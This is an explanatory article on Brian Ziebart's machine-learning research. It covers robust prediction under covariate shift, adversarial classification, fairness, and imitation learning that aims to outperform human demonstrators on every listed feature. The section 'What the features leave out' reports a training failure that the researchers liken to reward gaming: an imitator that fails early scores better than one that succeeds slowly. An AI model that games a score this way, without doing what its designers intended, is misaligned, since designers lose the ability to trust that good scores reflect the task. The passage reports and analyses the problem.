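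They also tested the view-based method on documents in six categories. Each document was originally in English and came with machine translations into four other languages, and the researchers treated each language as a view. In one test they trained on the English and French text and predicted from the German and French, so only the French was common to both. Guessing uniformly among six categories gives a log loss of 2.58 bits. The view-based method's loss was 1.88, compared with 2.44 for the 2014 method, 10.39 for reweighting and 11.04 for logistic regression. This means the view-based method typically gave the right category a probability of 27%, compared with 18% for the 2014 method, about one in 2,000 for logistic regression and 17% for chance.

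The original method did less well on other datasets. On spam filtering its loss was 1.804, compared with 0.969 for reweighting and 0.853 for the version with views. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a loss of at most 1, so the method did worse than if it had always given that answer, even though it was designed to avoid overconfidence. Its worst-case guarantee assumes correct densities and averages, and these experiments had only 100 training and 100 test examples from which to estimate them.

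The density ratio is the larger difficulty. Liu and Ziebart estimated it by training another classifier to tell training inputs from inputs encountered in use. If the two sets are equally large and this classifier gives an input a 20% chance of coming from the training set, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training this classifier requires inputs from the new setting, though not their labels. In their 2014 paper, they considered this realistic when a system makes many predictions in a batch, but acknowledged that some applications will not allow it. A car that encounters an object nobody anticipated has no such inputs to train on. The second classifier is also an ordinary logistic regression, which may be confidently wrong about an input unlike its training data, so the method to some extent moves the problem of overconfidence from the prediction to the density ratio estimate.

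Covariate shift also leaves out cases where the right answer for the same input changes. If a city turns a two-way street into a one-way street, the inputs to a navigation system may look the same as before. The density ratio then stays near 1, and the robust method will recommend the old route with full confidence.

### From log loss to other measures

Log loss suits a system that reports probabilities, but many applications are judged by other measures, such as the share of wrong answers, called the 0-1 loss. The 0-1 loss is hard to minimize directly because it jumps as a model's weights change, so standard methods minimize a smoother substitute. Ziebart's UIC page describes adversarial prediction as the reverse. His group keeps the exact performance measure and approximates the training data by letting an opponent choose any answers that match the data's average features.

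Even without training data, the penalties for different errors affect how the system plays the game. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian carries a penalty of 10 and braking for nothing carries a penalty of 1. If the system brakes with probability p, its expected penalty is 10(1 − p) when there is a pedestrian and p when there is not. The opponent will choose whichever is larger, so the system does best by making them equal, which happens when p is 10/11, or about 91%. If the two penalties were equal, the system would brake half the time. Training data narrow the opponent's options and so make the system's choices more informed.

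In 2016, Rizal Fathony, Liu, Kaiser Asif and Ziebart found a formula for the outcome of the game under the 0-1 loss, which removes the need to solve a separate optimization problem for each input. Their paper covers multiclass classification, where there are more than two possible answers. The institute lists it among the results of the grant program, along with a 2016 paper on predicting quantities under covariate shift. dblp lists a 2018 extension to general multiclass problems, as well as papers on answers with a natural order, such as ratings, and on measures that score a whole set of predictions together.

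The 2017 paper applied the 0-1 loss to covariate shift. In tests on four datasets, with 30 trials on each, the robust version diagnosed spinal conditions with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the same game without an allowance for the shift and 74.8% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. On spam the figures were 75.7%, 71.1% and 72.4%. Across the four datasets, allowing for the shift raised accuracy by between one and five percentage points. A reweighted support vector machine had the same accuracy as the ordinary one on all four, so the experiment is a poor guide to how reweighting compares. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), a later paper on the problem, cites four of the group's papers.

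Ashkan Rezaei, Liu, Omid Memarrast and Ziebart turned to fairness in *Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift* (2021). A rule that treats two groups equally in the training data may not do so elsewhere. For example, a lender might approve 80% of applicants with steady jobs and 40% of those without. If half of each group has a steady job, the lender approves 60% of both groups. In another city, where three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other have steady jobs, the same rule approves 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. Ziebart took a different approach to fairness in *Superhuman Fairness*, part of his later work on imitation.

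### Ziebart on safety

Tucker Davey interviewed Ziebart about this research for the institute's series on its grants. In the interview, *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (2018), Ziebart says that current models tend to assume that future data "will look a lot like the data they've seen in the past". An image detector trained on daytime images will not work well at night, and it may show no sign of the problem, continuing "to make strong predictions that are just inaccurate". Davey gives a hypothetical example of a detector whose accuracy drops from 80% by day to 40% on a rainy night.

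Ziebart would like a system to recognize its uncertainty and ask questions, as a person might. A car has no time to ask about an object in the road, so Davey suggests it could slow down and watch what other cars do.

Much of the interview concerns a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from tasks with no single right answer. Detectors mark objects by drawing boxes around them, and Ziebart says ten people asked to draw a box are likely to draw ten different ones. If a man is sitting in a car, some will include only the visible part of him and others will guess where his legs are. Ziebart's group adds noise to the training data to reflect this ambiguity, and trains detectors to produce boxes that overlap people's by at least 70%. Overlap is usually measured by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. By that measure, a box of the right size can be too far to one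 side by just over 17% of its width and still pass.

This should lower a detector's confidence about the edges of a half-hidden person. It is less clear that it would help the detector identify night images as unfamiliar, since people could disagree about boxes in daytime photographs and the training set would still contain no photographs taken at night. The density ratio deals with unfamiliar inputs more directly, but the interview does not discuss it.

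Davey quotes one result, from Ziebart's work with Sima Behpour and Kris Kitani on detecting objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The adversarial approach "improves performance by over 16%" compared with the best alternative way of augmenting the training data. The interview omits the underlying scores, so it is unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Starting from 50%, a 16% improvement could mean reaching 58% or 66%. In 2019, the three researchers published a paper on adversarial data augmentation for object detection.

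Ziebart's work was still limited to training settings at the time, but according to Davey, he believed it could scale up to autonomous cars and public transit. Ziebart calls overconfidence "kind of a fundamental issue in how we design these predictors" and says his group has been looking for "better first principles for machine learning". The interview does not mention catastrophic risk, open letters or the governance of AI.

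The institute also credits Ziebart with a workshop on ethics for AI at a 2016 conference in New York. This appears to be a mistake, because the conference program, IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists the workshop's organizers as Paula Boddington, Michael Wooldridge, Christopher Megone and Peter Millican. Wooldridge held a grant from the same grant program as Ziebart, for a project at Oxford on a code of ethics for AI research.

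## Imitation that aims to outperform its demonstrators

The 2008 driver model matches people's average behavior, mistakes included. A planner can improve on the average by choosing the best route under the learned weights, but the weights come from all the demonstrations, so a few very bad ones can distort them. Since 2022 Ziebart has sought behavior that is at least as good as every demonstration on every performance measure. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues argue that this is the ideal goal for imitation learning and for AI more broadly.

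Ziebart's three co-authors, Sanjiban Choudhury, Xinyan Yan and Paul Vernaza, worked at Aurora Innovation, a self-driving vehicle company. Ziebart listed only UIC as his affiliation, so the paper is not evidence that he held a position at Aurora. Its experiments involve moving a computer cursor, not driving.

### Subdominance

Suppose an imitator's route takes 9 minutes with three left turns, and a driver's own route takes 12 minutes with two. A driver who minds a left turn as much as one extra minute prefers the imitator's route, which is equivalent to 12 minutes rather than 14. A driver who minds a left turn as much as five extra minutes prefers the original, which is equivalent to 22 minutes rather than 24. But if the driver's own route takes 10 minutes with four left turns, the imitator's is better for anyone who dislikes both delay and left turns. Behavior that is no worse on any feature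 Pareto dominates the demonstration. This can be achieved without knowing how much weight each driver gives to time and left turns, even if the weights differ for every driver.

Often no single behavior dominates all the demonstrations, so the paper measures how far an imitator falls short. Its subdominance on feature k is

max(0, αₖ × (imitator's cost − demonstrator's cost) + βₖ)

where αₖ is a weight and βₖ is the margin by which the imitator should win. The total is the sum over features, or in another version the largest value. With weights and margins of 1, the imitator at (9, 3) has a subdominance of 0 against the demonstration at (10, 4), because it wins by exactly the margin on both costs. Against (12, 2), it scores 0 on time and 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 on left turns, for a total of 2.

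If a third driver takes a terrible route at (30, 20), the average demonstration moves from (11, 3) to about (17.3, 8.7), and feature matching trains a model to reproduce that new average. The imitator at (9, 3) easily beats the terrible route, so its subdominance relative to that route is 0 and the route doesn't affect what it learns.

Aiming to outperform demonstrators also partly addresses the problem of systematic human error. The 2022 paper argues that modeling how people make mistakes is harder than imitating them well. For example, a driver may avoid a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed. If the listed measures to minimize are travel time and left turns, and crossing the bridge reduces both, a program can learn to cross it without working out why the driver never did.

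### How the program learns, and what it guarantees

The program learns two sets of weights. One determines how a planner trades the costs off against each other, and the other, the α values, determines how heavily each shortfall counts. The paper fixes β at 1, so the winning margin in a feature's own units is 1/α. If α is 2 for travel time, the imitator has to win by only half a minute, but each minute of shortfall adds 2 to its score. Setting α to zero gives a score of 1 on that feature whatever the imitator does, so ignoring every feature does not bring the score to zero.

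In each round, the planner finds the best behavior under the current planning weights. The program then finds the support vectors, which are the demonstrations that this behavior does not beat by more than the margin on some feature. It raises a feature's α when the behavior outperforms a support vector and lowers it when the support vector is better. Finally, it raises the planning weights for the features with support vectors, so that the planner emphasizes them in the next round.

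In this work, a system is "78% superhuman" if, for 78% of human demonstrations, it does at least as well on every listed feature. Ties count, and the size of any improvement does not matter.

The paper proves that, on average over training samples, the superhuman share on new demonstrations is at least

1 − (number of support vectors) / (number of demonstrations)

With 200 demonstrations and 30 support vectors, for example, the bound is 85%. The proof works by leaving out each demonstration in turn. If the program already beat that demonstration by more than the margin, leaving it out changes nothing and the program would still have beaten it as a new example, so only the support vectors can cause failures.

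The guarantee requires new demonstrations to come from the same population as the old ones. The designer also has to supply the features and know that less of each is better. Raw speed would not qualify, since a car can be too slow as well as too fast. The main analysis assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. An appendix extends the analysis to random outcomes, but the method then requires each demonstrator's average costs, which are hard to estimate from a single attempt.

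### Pointing at targets

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 20 people who each moved a cursor to 300 circular targets. They trained the method on 200 of these tasks and tested it on the other 100. The six costs were squared distance from the target, squared speed and squared acceleration, each measured both along the straight line to the target and across it.

The new method was 78% superhuman, compared with 50% for the best path under the costs learned by the 2008 method. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the 2008 method's score to at most 72%. It gradually hurt the new method, because it removed useful examples of the people in the test. Once the researchers had removed 70% of the training demonstrations, the 2008 method was ahead. When they also removed slow demonstrations from the test, the new method stayed ahead throughout.

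The new method also depended less on the choice of training examples. When it learned from one task instead of 200, its behavior was 1.03% worse on average, as measured by its own learned costs, compared with 3.68% for the older method.

Three of the six costs were easy to beat people on, because a program that moves the cursor in a straight line has no cost across the line, while a human hand always wobbles a little. The comparison therefore depended mostly on movement along the line, where getting close to the target sooner means moving faster. That trade-off is real, but much simpler than the ones a driver faces.

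### Beating human decisions on fairness

In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) apply the same idea to decisions about people. Designers of fair classifiers usually choose a trade-off between accuracy and a measure of fairness, such as demographic parity (equal rates of favorable decisions across groups) or equalized odds (equal error rates across groups). They question whether designers are choosing the right trade-offs, and propose outperforming human decisions on all the measures at once.

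In a made-up example, a loan officer decides a batch of applications with a 20% error rate and a 10-percentage-point gap between two groups' approval rates. A classifier with an 18% error rate and an 8-point gap is better however the two measures are weighted. One with a 12% error rate and an 11-point gap is much more accurate, but someone who cares mainly about the gap could still prefer the loan officer.

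The researchers compared their method with five others on four measures of accuracy and fairness. They used the standard datasets Adult, where the task is to predict from census data whether someone has a high income, and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending by criminal defendants. The "human" decisions were synthetic, so the experiments can show how well the method improves on flawed decisions of the kind the researchers generated, but not whether it would outperform actual loan officers or judges, whose mistakes may follow different patterns.

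### Good enough for the demonstrator

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets demonstrations using Herbert Simon's 1956 theory that people facing hard decisions often settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best. A novice playing a lunar lander game, for example, may be satisfied with any landing that avoids a crash, even a slow and jerky one. Rushit Shah (who did not work on the vase experiments) and Nikolaos Agadakos contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Synthia Sasulski, Ali Farajzadeh, Choudhury (by then at Cornell University) and Ziebart. An earlier version, *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (2024), appeared at a workshop on pluralistic alignment, which is about serving people with different values.

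The program never learns each person's standard for what is acceptable, which can change with experience, tiredness or the weather. It assumes that people find their own demonstrations acceptable, so anything that does at least as well on every relevant feature should be acceptable too.

The 2022 method needs a planner that can find the best behavior for any set of weights, which is impractical for many realistic tasks. The new method uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, with subdominance as the quantity to reduce. It can also compare short stretches of behavior instead of whole attempts. If a player starts clumsily but lands well, the whole attempt is easy to beat and the program would learn little from it, but it can still learn from the landing.

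The team tested several versions on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making three kinds of robot hop, run or walk. A deliberately imperfect program provided 100 demonstrations of each task. The team scored each imitator by dividing how often it did at least as well as a demonstration on every feature by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did so. The version that learned by trial and error from whole attempts scored above 1 on all five tasks, from 1.03 to 2.64. These scores are ratios, so the underlying rates may be low. If demonstrations match or beat one another 5% of the time, a score of 1.44 means the imitator matches or beats them about 7% of the time.

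That version also beat the demonstrations' average score on all five tasks, as measured by each task's own scoring rule, which the program had no access to. On the hopping robot task, it averaged 1,470 points, compared with 858 for the demonstrations, but a version of T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, reached 2,657.

The team also collected lunar landings by non-experts using a game controller. The same version scored 193, above the human average of 173 but well below the best human landing, which scored 303. Every competing method had a negative score. The other four versions of the new method scored between −487 and 6, so success with human data depended heavily on which version was used.

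### What the features leave out

An imitator can beat people on every listed feature and still do worse on one that nobody listed. If the driver avoids the bridge because of a toll, and tolls are not among the listed features, the program will cross it just as it would if the driver had avoided it by mistake. Its subdominance would be the same in both cases.

Shah and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in training. Suppose every step costs 10 until the task succeeds. A person succeeds at a total cost of 40. One imitator succeeds more slowly at a cost of 60, and another fails early at a cost of 30. The failed attempt has lower subdominance than the slow success, so training favors it. The researchers compare this to reward gaming, where a system gets a good score without doing what its designers wanted, and trace it to a mismatch between the cost features and the task. Once someone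 has noticed the problem, adding a constant cost for each step missing from a short attempt solves it.

The paper's results suggest the mismatch can be large. For each simulated task, the table shows the method that most often matched or beat demonstrations on the listed features, and its average score on the task itself. GAIL, an older method, trains an imitator to be hard to tell apart from the demonstrator.

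| Task | Best method on listed features | Ratio | Task score | Demonstrations' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | New method, short stretches | 2.68 | 199 | 116 |
| Lunar lander | New method, learned features | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |
| Hopping robot | GAIL | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Running robot | GAIL | 3.99 | 1,595 | 686 |
| Walking robot | Behavioral cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |

On three of the five tasks, the method that did best on the listed features scored below the average demonstration. This may be because costs add up over time, so a robot that falls over early accumulates little cost.

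The 2022 paper defines "superhuman" relative to a given set of features, assumes the designer provides them, and leaves learning them to future work. *Superhuman Fairness* describes its classifier as "oblivious" to ideas of fairness outside the listed measures. The method in the 2025 paper learns features from judgments about which demonstrations are acceptable, but the paper acknowledges that a formal guarantee may be impossible in that case. The lunar lander program in the table used features learned this way.

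Listing more features helps only up to a point, because the imitator has to beat people on every one. If it has an independent 95% chance of beating them on each feature, it has a 74% chance of beating them on all of six features and a 36% chance on all of twenty. Removing a feature can never lower a given behavior's superhuman percentage, so a high percentage may be partly due to measuring few features.

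### Improvement for people who disagree

Ziebart's newest papers are about people who want different things. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue that an imitator can match or exceed the average reward without supporting the different kinds of behavior people demonstrated. If half of a group of drivers take the highway and the rest take a quiet road, one compromise route may suit neither group. The researchers instead compare whole distributions of rewards across a range of possible reward functions. Their method pairs the imitator's attempts with demonstrations, so that different attempts can suit different people.

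*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) extends this aim to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Standard methods usually treat disagreement between users as noise and optimize for the average user, so the majority's preferences can override everyone else's. The new method starts with an existing system and looks for changes that leave no user worse off.

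Suppose the system gives answers A, B and C equally often. One user ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Replacing A with B would make the first user worse off, but both users put C last, so the system can give C less often and A or B more often. This kind of change is safe for any reward function consistent with the rankings, so the method does not have to estimate how much each user prefers one answer to another.

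The researchers tried this on a simulated robot that moves from a start to a goal. Both users preferred short paths, but only one cared about avoiding certain gray regions. The researchers measured gains over the original system in standard deviations of that system's reward.

| Method | First user | Second user | Equal mix of both users' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a mix of the true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
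| Self-play preference optimization | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| New method | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only the new method helped both users, although self-play, which compares the system's own outputs with each other, produced a larger gain on the mixed reward. Which method is better depends on how much it matters that neither user ends up worse off.

Rankings also remove the need for a list of features, since a user can rank an answer lower for any reason. But users can only rank on what they notice, and the guarantee covers only the users whose rankings the system has. The test used two simulated users and no language model.
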